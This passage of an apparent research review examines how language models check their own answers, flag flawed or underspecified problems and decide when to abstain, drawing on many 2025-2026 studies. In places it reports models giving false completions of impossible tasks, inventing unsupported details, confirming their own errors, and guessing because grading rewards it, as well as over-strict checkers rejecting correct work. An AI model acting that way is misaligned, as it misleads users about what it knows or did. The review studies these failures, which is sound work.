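This table is unusually useful because it counts correct and wrong entries separately. If the final lists contain only entries from the drafts, the two-step check kept about 64% of the correct entries (a ≈ 0.64) and about 23% of the wrong ones (b ≈ 0.23). Precision doubled, but only to 36%, because so few of the drafted entries were correct. The factored version did better on a second set of lists, based on Wikipedia categories, where wrong entries fell from 4.05 to 1.52 per list and correct ones only from 0.55 to 0.52.

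The model still answers every question from its own memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the procedure may confirm a wrong answer when it has no outside data, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. If the model consistently gives New York as Clinton's birthplace, it will leave her on the list.

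The method also needs some adjustment for mathematics. In the two-step and factored versions, the model sees only the questions. That is enough for a question about someone's birthplace, but the model can't answer "How does the problem define ⊗?" without the problem statement. A mathematical version should hide the draft but still show the model the problem statement.

### Checking a guess first: verification-first

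Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, reversed the usual order. They supply an answer before the model has done any work, and it can be an arbitrary one. For mathematics problems they always used the number 1, with a prompt along these lines:

> I guess the answer is 1, but that may be wrong. Check my guess against the problem and explain what you find. Then solve the problem step by step.

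Wu and Yao use the familiar puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. To check a guess of $1, the model has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the pair $3, which uses both conditions. With both conditions written down, it is more likely to reach the correct answer of 5 cents. Wu and Yao argue that a bad guess helps because it violates a condition the model might otherwise have overlooked.

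Accuracy rose for every model tested, compared with a prompt to think step by step. The table shows accuracy before and after the change for three of the models. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH 500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.0% → 87.2% | 59.8% → 65.6% | 30.8% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.9% → 95.8% | 75.6% → 78.8% | 42.4% → 44.9% |
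| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% → 88.6% | 45.6% → 52.6% | 27.1% → 30.3% |

The gains were smaller on the science questions, where errors come more often from a missing fact than from an overlooked condition. The replies were 22% to 46% longer on average, so some of the improvement may come from the extra writing.

Wu and Yao report that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a much stronger model, reached 94.9% on GPQA-Diamond with verification-first, which they describe as about 30% fewer errors. The set has 198 questions, so the difference is roughly four answers, and another run could easily shift the result by that much.

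The method also leads models, especially smaller ones, to wrong answers on some problems that they get right with the ordinary prompt. In one problem about renovating a house, the model correctly rejected the guess of 1 but then misread "increased the value by 150%" as meaning that the final value was 150% of the purchase price. Wu and Yao suggest accepting an answer only when the ordinary prompt and verification-first agree, but they don't report the coverage or precision of this filter.

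They also tested a version for programming, in which the model checks its own earlier answer instead of an arbitrary guess. Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, in one attempt. It reached 85.9% when it reviewed both its answer and the reasoning behind it, and 90.2% when it saw only the answer and then solved the problem again from scratch. On a second set, MBPP, reviewing the reasoning gave no gain, while seeing only the answer and solving again raised the score from 56.8% to 61.5%. As with the draft in Chain-of-Verification, the model did better when it saw less of its earlier work.

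All of these problems have answers, and the prompt ends by asking for one. On the ⊗ problem, trying to check the guess of 1 might well expose the missing definition, since the model can't compute anything without it. Wu and Yao did not test whether the model would then stop or interpret ⊗ as addition.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Early enthusiasm for self-correction came partly from the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested this on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They chose tasks where a simple program can check any solution without error. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of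 moves to rearrange a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a second call to GPT-4 judged it. If the verdict was "wrong", GPT-4 received the criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a second condition, the error-free program replaced the judge and reported only whether the solution was right or wrong. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on 100 instances of each task. The last two come from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts.

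| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Program as judge | Correct solutions accepted (a) | Wrong solutions accepted (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks and improved its score by 15 points on the other, Blocksworld. The program improved results on all four. With self-critique, GPT-4's scores collapsed in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld because it rejected nearly every correct solution and then usually produced a worse one. In graph colouring, the solutions it approved were less likely to be correct than the ones it rejected.

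Most of the benefit came from making many attempts and having a program check them reliably, and the criticism itself contributed little. When the researchers removed all feedback and repeated the original question up to 25 times, stopping once the program accepted a solution, accuracy reached 42% on Game of 24 and 44% on graph colouring.

Whether self-critique helps on Game of 24 depends on the measure. It lowered accuracy from 5% to 3%, but it could have prevented most false final answers. Suppose GPT-4 had made one attempt at each of 100 puzzles and withheld the answers it rejected. At the acceptance rates in the table, it would have given about 4 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, instead of 5 correct and 95 wrong. That is almost 90% fewer false answers, though precision would still be poor, at about 29%. The same filter would have been useless for graph colouring. The Game of 24 figures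 are rough estimates because Stechly and colleagues measured the acceptance rates on a wider range of puzzles, including easier ones.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current one checks a colouring. A check can fail by rejecting correct work or by accepting wrong work, and these two failures are still worth measuring separately.

### Why a model accepts its own mistakes

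Newer models seem more prone to the second failure. A model that misreads a condition while solving a problem is likely to misread it again while checking, and then the wrong answer looks right. Suppose a check accepts every error it shares with the solver and 10% of the rest. If no errors are shared, it accepts 10% of wrong answers. If 30% are shared, it accepts 37%. When 60% of the solver's answers are correct and the check accepts 90% of those, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 93% to 78%. Repeating the check doesn't solve this, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

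In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school and competition mathematics, and science questions. Models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (such as a smaller Qwen3 model), and those of models from other families. Unlike the models that Gorbett and Jana tested, each one reasoned in writing before giving its verdict.

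Their main measure, verifier gain, is the precision of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy, or pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p in the notation above. The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, and better solvers were no better at improving their own results. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a related model had written it. When one model checked a different model's work, it accepted wrong solutions more often if the two models' solutions were more similar. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so could a preference for familiar-looking reasoning.

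The strongest model families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from a self-check. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving, so a separate request mostly repeats what they have done. Phrases such as "let me check" are an imperfect sign of real checking, but they appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

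Some of the small gain is also due to the solver's high accuracy. A solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, however good the check is. The check with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 adds 27 points at p = 0.6 but less than 4 at p = 0.95. A strong model can therefore show a larger gain when it judges weaker solvers than when it judges itself. This makes the acceptance rate for wrong answers better evidence of a weakness in checking than the gain alone. In both Qwen families, that rate rose for self-checks after reasoning fine-tuning.

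Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in logic and mathematics than in factual recall. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, but checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it. Checking a long research proof may be more like checking a fact if the proof depends on whether some lemma is true.

### How the wording changes the checker

How a model is told to check its answer can change how well it checks. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eight checking prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images. After each answer, the model checked its work and tried again if its verdict was no. Five prompts asked directly for a yes or no, each from a different angle. The other three had the model first write and answer one, two or three questions of its own, much as in Chain-of-Verification.

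On general questions about images, accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% across the direct prompts. It was 51.7% with one generated question and 50.2% with three. On questions about tables, every direct prompt (55.0% to 57.0%) did better than every generated one (51.4% to 53.7%). On science questions, all eight prompts scored within two points of each other. No direct prompt was best on all three sets, and accuracy fell on every set as the number of generated questions rose.

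More questions gave this model more chances to introduce new errors, so a longer check is not always better. This is consistent with the gains from Chain-of-Verification on lists, where each question could test one entry. The comparison covers one 3-billion-parameter model and reports only final-answer accuracy, so it does not directly measure how many wrong answers a filter would have stopped.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared three grading prompts on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models. The models judged proofs of olympiad-level problems that other models had written and human experts had graded. One prompt gave few instructions, another supplied a grading rubric, and the third demanded a strict check of each step. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share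 of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected.

The strict prompt performed worst. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% at high reasoning effort. With this prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model working step by step may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

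Whether such strictness is worthwhile depends on p. Suppose a strict prompt lowers a from 0.9 to 0.5 and b from 0.2 to 0.02. When 60 of 100 answers are correct, the strict prompt withholds 30 correct answers, while the lenient one withholds 6, and it removes only about 7 more wrong ones. When 10 of 100 are correct, the strict prompt withholds 5 correct answers instead of 1, but it raises precision from 33% to 74%. A user who faces very hard problems may reasonably prefer the strict prompt even if its balanced accuracy is lower. But a prompt that makes the model reject more answers without raising a/b does not improve precision.

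Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that a model's written check can be superficial whether it approves a step or rejects it. Qwen3 8B approved a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and its check repeated the error. The correct result is x + 59. In another case, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area over which side counted as the length. The researchers could make the model stricter or more lenient by changing its internal signals at the paragraph break just before it discussed a step. This suggests that the model often leans towards a verdict before it writes the explanation, so asking for a longer explanation may not change the verdict. Making every judgement stricter caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions.

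Naik and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which the checker reproduces a proof's flawed reasoning and approves it. In another, the checker notices a gap, fills it with its own argument, and passes the proof as if the author had supplied that argument. The researchers use this tendency in one prompt by telling the model to repair the proof, then mark it incorrect if the repair was more than trivial. They built 12 such prompts with help from a coding agent, and for nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to the actual error. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the error in only 108.

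Some of the prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs, so rejecting a proof after any single objection would discard too many correct ones. The researchers built a second set of prompts for general use, which runs 8 different prompts over 12 calls and accepts a proof if at least 8 calls approve it. This raised the balanced accuracy of the open-weight models by up to 9.1% over their best single prompt. The models were judging proofs by other models, so the gain may be smaller when a model judges its own proof and the same mistaken belief affects all 12 calls.

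## Does requiring a verification status reduce false answers to flawed or underspecified problems?

A self-check prevents a false final answer only if the model acts on the result. A status field is meant to ensure this by making the model report the result in a form that the user or their software can act on. Yang and Wang's study of impossible engineering problems is the most direct test of such a field.

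### Matched problems

In each of the study's 30 pairs, the sound twin and the flawed twin contain the same questions and differ in only one number or assumption. The pairs cover five designs, with six pairs each, including the beam with the contradictory gauge. In the flawed twins of the other four designs, a beam has to carry more than its collapse load, a curved strip meant to work as a snap-through switch is too flat to snap, a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed, and a disk is said to still grip its shaft after a spin test that would have loosened it.

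The sound twin shows whether the model could have solved the problem, and it exposes a model that rejects everything. To check the answers, each one was computed with two independent methods, which had to agree to one part in a million. OpenSees, a separate engineering program, confirmed the flaws in three of the five designs.

Fourteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attempted the problems without tools in late September 2026. Each reply had to end with a short block of structured data containing a status ("solved" or "cannot solve"), the answers, and a one-sentence reason if the status was "cannot solve". The ordinary prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed. Either "cannot solve" or a withheld answer counted as a rejection.

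With this prompt, GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed twins. Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at mechanics explains some but not all of this spread. Opus 4.8 solved more of a separate set of 25 sound problems than GPT-5.5 did (19 versus 16), but it rejected fewer flawed twins (7 versus 28).

### Noticing a flaw and reporting it

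Because a rejection rate does not show why a model failed to reject a problem, the researchers had two AI models sort each failure into one of three classes. These raters did not know which model had written a reply. In a "noted" failure, the reply states the flaw but still reports "solved". In a "misjudged" failure, the model runs a check that should expose the flaw but draws the wrong conclusion. In an "unexamined" failure, the reply contains neither a check nor any mention of the flaw. The two raters agreed on 94% of 232 replies, and a third model settled the rest. No human expert checked the labels. For "noted" replies, the researchers also compared the numbers with the solution to a corrected problem.

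The recent Anthropic models Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed twins. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 gave answers to a corrected problem. In eight of those 11, the model set the gauge reading aside and solved the rest of the beam problem. Five of the 11 mentioned the flaw only in the prose, so software that read both the status and the reason line would still have missed it.

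Older models failed differently. Sonnet 5 misjudged 14 of its 30 flawed twins. For example, in the beam problem it took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Opus 4.8 noted the flaw in 8 of its 23 failures, but still calculated numbers for the impossible state in 5 of those 8. Haiku 4.5 did not examine 21 of its 30 flawed twins.

A field that only made reporting easier could therefore prevent nearly all the failures of the three recent models, but it would prevent few of those of Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5. However, the raters saw only the final replies, so in a failure rated "unexamined", the model could have had a doubt in its reasoning and left it out of the reply.

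### The instruction and the field, separately

The other prompts added the instruction to check the statement, replaced the "cannot solve" field with the "flawed" one, or did both. Yang and Wang compared the prompts on five Anthropic models, using the first nine pairs they wrote. The table shows how many of the nine flawed twins each model rejected.

| Model | Neither change | Instruction only | Field only | Both |
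|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Opus 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total of 45 | 18 | 43 | 43 | 44 |

Either change alone brought rejections close to the maximum with no false alarms on the matching sound twins, while the combined prompt caused one false alarm. The first and last columns come from runs made about a day and a half before the other two, and the same model can vary a lot between runs. Opus 5 rejected 3, 6 and 9 of the same nine flawed twins in three runs with the ordinary prompt. Using each model's best run with the ordinary prompt raises the baseline only to 27 of 45, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The near-equal totals do not show that the two changes are equally effective, because there was almost no room above 43 for a difference to appear.

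To address the timing problem for the new field, Yang and Wang ran a second round of tests, comparing it side by side with the ordinary prompt on all 30 pairs with four of the models. Each cell below gives the result for the ordinary prompt, then for the new field. The last column counts pairs in which the model both solved the sound twin and rejected the flawed one. A usage limit cut the Sonnet 5 run short, so its row covers 16 pairs.

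| Model | Flawed twins rejected | Sound twins solved | False alarms | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

The gains in rejection were statistically significant for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. This is good evidence that the field makes a difference, but the size of the effect is less certain. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed twins in earlier runs with the ordinary prompt, and compared with those runs, the field would have added between 1 and 7 rejections instead of 18. The researchers could not tell whether the provider had changed the model between runs or whether Opus 5's results normally vary that much. Six of Sonnet 5's 16 calls on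 flawed twins with the ordinary prompt also ended without a reply, so some of its apparent gain comes from calls that had not produced a false answer.

### What the field cost

Three of the four models solved fewer sound problems with the new field. False alarms account for only part of this drop. Opus 4.8 solved five fewer and raised two false alarms, while Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer and raised none. The remaining losses are wrong answers to sound problems, which are also false final answers, except perhaps for a few calls that ended without a reply.

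The result for Sonnet 5.5 changes when both kinds of twin are counted. If every reply that was neither correct nor a rejection counts as a false final answer, its total rose from 3 to 5 and its precision fell from 91% to 83%. Opus 4.8's false final answers fell from 27 to 9, and its precision rose from 47% to 68%. Opus 5's false final answers fell from 20 to 0.

Half of the problems in this test are flawed, which is probably far more than an engineer would meet in ordinary work. With the new field, Opus 4.8's rate of false answers fell by 70 percentage points on the flawed twins but rose by 10 points on the sound ones. At those rates, the two effects would cancel out if one problem in eight were flawed, and with fewer flawed problems the field would increase false final answers overall. That estimate is rough because the extra errors on sound twins could be chance. Even a loss of five solved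 problems with no gains would give a p-value of about 0.06. But three of the four models solved fewer sound twins with the field, so the effect is worth measuring again.

The combined prompt also led five of the 14 models to raise more false alarms than the ordinary prompt did in the first round, which used the nine original pairs. False alarms rose from zero to three for Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from zero to two for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to one for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had already rejected every flawed twin with the ordinary prompt, so the combined prompt could not improve on that, and the number of pairs in which the model got both twins right fell from 7 to 4. For Opus 4.8, that number rose from 1 to 8.

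The results were better on 20 pairs of simpler, single-topic problems. Some of the flawed problems in this set are missing data, so the set covers underspecified problems as well as contradictory ones. Across 13 models, the combined prompt raised rejections of flawed twins from 143 to 239 out of 260. False alarms rose from none to 12, 8 of them from gpt-oss-120b. For most of the models, the combined prompt therefore prevented many false answers to simple flawed problems while adding very few false alarms.

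### An outlet or a hint

Yang and Wang credit the gain to the field as a whole because they simultaneously changed the label, added the list of defect types and asked for a sentence naming the flaw. Any of these changes could have produced the gain, alone or with the others.

One explanation is that the field lets the model report something it has already noticed. The original field had no accurate label for a model that could see the contradiction and also solve a corrected problem, since "cannot solve" implies inability and "solved" is true only of the corrected problem. The other explanation is that the model looks for contradictory data because a "contradictory data" option suggests that some problems contain it.

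The recent models' results fit the outlet explanation. In the first round, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 had stated the flaw in every flawed twin they failed to reject, and with the new field they rejected all of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the raters did not read the second-round replies, so it is unknown whether Opus 5 stated the flaw in the 18 flawed twins it failed to reject with the ordinary prompt in that round.

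Opus 4.8's results are harder to explain this way. With the ordinary prompt, it identified the flaw in only 15 of 30 flawed twins, counting both rejections and "noted" failures. With the new field, it rejected all 30. Sonnet 5 went from identifying 5 of 30 to rejecting 25 of 29. Having a place to report flaws cannot by itself help a model report one it has not noticed. Unless these models had noticed many more flaws than their replies mentioned, the field must also have led them to check, which Yang and Wang allow for too.

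The word "flawed" was not essential, since the models still rejected 43 of 45 flawed twins in the instruction-only test, which kept the old "cannot solve" label. But that test cannot show whether the models needed to be told to look for flaws or only what to do when they found one, because the instruction included both. The field-only test cannot show this either, because its list of defect types repeats much of what the instruction warns about. A field that offered "flawed" without the list would better test the outlet explanation.

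A hint could also work by making a model more likely to call any problem flawed, including sound ones. The larger Anthropic models raised few false alarms on the sound twins, so this can't be the main explanation for their results. On the nine original pairs, however, the combined prompt raised Haiku 4.5's rejections from 1 to 4 on the flawed twins and from 0 to 3 on the sound ones, which looks more like general caution than better detection.

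### When the form has no room for "unknown"

Other researchers have tested the effect of an option to decline more directly, by adding or removing it. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post. The models were given the number of likes (12,400) and replies (870) but not the text of any reply, so any description of the replies was invented. Only the answer format changed: a few sentences of prose, a form that accepted "insufficient evidence", or a form that required a definite value. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

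| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows how much a missing outlet can matter. It almost never invented a reaction in prose, always did so when the form left no alternative, and stopped when the form accepted "insufficient evidence". In a second test, with support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, it labelled the customer's mood in all 20 cases. Yet it never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field accepted free text and it could write that no quote was available. (Haiku 4.5 scored 0% in the last column by refusing to fill in the form at all, which would break most software that expected one.)

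The option to answer "insufficient evidence" helped the other models much less. Even with it, Sonnet 4.6 and all nine open-weight models in the test invented a reaction at least 60% of the time. Usman then forced five of the open-weight models to produce a valid form by blocking any token that would break the format. In 200 trials, they never declined to answer any of the three fields that described the reaction, but they did decline 12 times on a fourth field, about how controversial the post was. This shows that they could produce the words for declining, so the format doesn't explain the invented reactions. A status field is unlikely to be enough for a model that invents a reaction when answering in prose.

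Usman also tested an instruction not to infer how people felt. It cut inventions from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task, but had no effect on four of the six models when they used the form that required a definite value. A cautious prompt that works in ordinary conversation therefore may not work when the model has to fill in a form.

Letting a model end an impossible task by flagging it for a person can reduce false completions, even when the prompt already asks the model to stop. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), this option cut false completions of impossible coding tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

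### Medical questions and other everyday requests

The closest test of an instruction on practical questions comes from medicine. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from two medical sets and removed the correct option from half of them. The required response format let models leave the choice blank and give an abstention code. Although the baseline prompt already allowed abstention, the five models still chose a wrong option on about 70% of the altered questions.

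The second prompt kept the same form but told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that an option was clearly correct, adding that "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." Wrong choices on the altered questions fell to about 48% in both sets, though the improvement varied widely by model. In the set based on US licensing exams, the rate fell from 75% to 29% for Grok 3, from 81% to 65% for Claude Opus 4.7, and only from 55% to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 3 also lost accuracy on the intact questions, while the other four models lost an average of one percentage point.

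This result and the gain from Kirichenko and colleagues' system prompt on a broader set of questions both support the finding that an instruction can help when the form stays the same. But the improvement from the medical prompt was much smaller than in the engineering study. One likely reason is that the medical prompt told the models to consult their confidence but did not suggest that the correct option might be missing. A model confident in the best remaining option can follow that prompt and still choose it.

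Handler and colleagues also tested 861 health conversations without any status field, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot every day. One patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context. When questions lacked important details but contained no obvious sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more information in 73% to 96% of cases. A prompt that told them to express uncertainty when they lacked information reduced inappropriate answers across the whole set by only 4 to 8 percentage points. It did not make the models ask for clarification or refer patients elsewhere more often when the question already contained enough detail. AI judges scored these replies and agreed with each other well, but not perfectly.

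A correct status also requires the model to judge the evidence correctly. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whether something was missing from a record, such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the model sees the complete list of titles and the phrase is not there, the answer is no. If it sees only the first 20 search results, the answer is unknown. Each of the 2,500 pairs of questions kept the wording and the listed facts the same and changed only the description of how much the list covered, so always answering "unknown" fails on half of the questions.

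Models from three families often treated partial lists as complete. Changing the prompt tended to replace unjustified "no" answers with needless "unknown" answers, or the reverse, rather than consistently reducing both. In another version, the model had to state what the question and the evidence each covered before giving its verdict. Errors most often first appeared in the description of the evidence. In such cases, the status accurately reflects the model's mistaken judgement.

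Results like these can also depend on the exact wording. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) added one sentence on how to handle the empty case, where the correct severity is "none", and kept the form and the rest of the prompt fixed. Wrong severity labels fell from 87.5% to 31.3%. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), models had to rate pain from a transcript with no information about it, and some prompts appealed to authority to press for an answer. GPT-5.2 abstained 18% of the time with one such wording and 100% of the time with another. Yang and Wang used only one wording of each prompt, so a reworded instruction or field could do noticeably better or worse.

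## Does it help to tell the model how its answer will be scored or checked?

Stating a scoring rule in the prompt is meant to give a model a reason to decline, since a status field only makes declining possible. The idea comes from an argument about how researchers usually grade language models.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares a model to a student whose exam gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can only help, so a student who wants the highest score should never leave a blank. Even a one-in-365 guess at a stranger's birthday has a better expected score than "I don't know". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

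The same grading affects which models look best. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. The second ranks higher, with 64 points against 60, despite giving 36 false answers. Developers who train and select models on such scores will tend to favour the one that guesses. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false statements. The researchers therefore doubt that a few extra tests for false statements will help much while the main tests continue to reward guessing.

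The math in this argument is simple and sound, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker who cares only about the score. It does not show how much of a real model's guessing comes from such grading. The training results in *Honesty Is a Race* make the explanation more plausible, because a larger penalty for errors moved the trained model from almost never abstaining to almost always abstaining.

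The argument also assumes that every question has an answer that would earn the point. The problem with the undefined ⊗ has no definite answer that deserves it, so if the grading is correct, a guess scores the same as an abstention. Right-or-wrong grading could still encourage the guess indirectly, because a model that isn't sure whether a problem is sound gives up a possible point by declining and loses nothing by answering.

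### Stating the price of a mistake

The proposed remedy is to tell the model the scoring rule described earlier. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

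The rule can use other scales without changing the best decision. In the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes them, an abstention earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scale that rewards correct answers less and also penalises errors. Here are all three at t = 0.75:

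| Scale | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Expected gain from answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | 1 | 0 | −3 | 4(p − 0.75) |
| Open rubric | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | p − 0.75 |
| Rescaled penalty | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | p − 0.75 |

Several exams have penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates were told about the penalty in advance, as models would be under the proposal. If the threshold is hidden, one model may be best for a user who wants many answers and another for a user who can't tolerate mistakes. With a stated threshold, a single model could serve both by adjusting how often it answers.

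The rule fails if the model overestimates p. Suppose a model estimates that it has a 90% chance of being right but is actually right 60% of the time. At t = 0.75, its estimated gain is 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses 0.6 on average. It would score higher by abstaining every time, even though it applied the rule correctly. Overconfidence is a particular concern for open conjectures, where researchers have measured it directly.

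### Do models follow the stated price?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose a set number of points, from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% confident when it is 100.

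The models kept answering nearly every question regardless of the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed, which is reasonable because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Many models failed at deciding when to answer, giving answers even when their stated confidence was well below the threshold. An extra instruction to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

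Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule to the model's stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer, and calculated the score it would have received. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. They scaled the scores to compare different penalties, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

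| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration gap | Score from its own decisions | Score with the rule applied for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 58 points | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 84 points | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | 47 points | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The improvement in the last column shows that the models' stated confidence contained useful information they had not used. But every score in that column is still negative. Even if the models had followed the rule perfectly, their inflated confidence would have made them answer too often, and they would have scored higher by not answering at all.

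Moon examined why a stated threshold fails. A model can follow a threshold only if it has a way to abstain, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training, on short factual questions. The prompt stated an open rubric and, in some runs, also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

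At t = 0.75, that one line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. This increase doesn't show that the models had started to follow the rule, because with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than a percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model whose estimate of p stays the same should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. For one of the 12 versions, this happened on as many as 40% of the questions.

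Poor estimates of p can't explain all of this, because Moon also tried supplying the estimate. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the probability is 80%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. The models barely took the threshold into account, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means switching exactly when the rule requires.

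Larger models respond more to a stated threshold. According to Moon, the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric test abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained. Moon also describes an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which large models responded to a stated threshold but did not match it. For example, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

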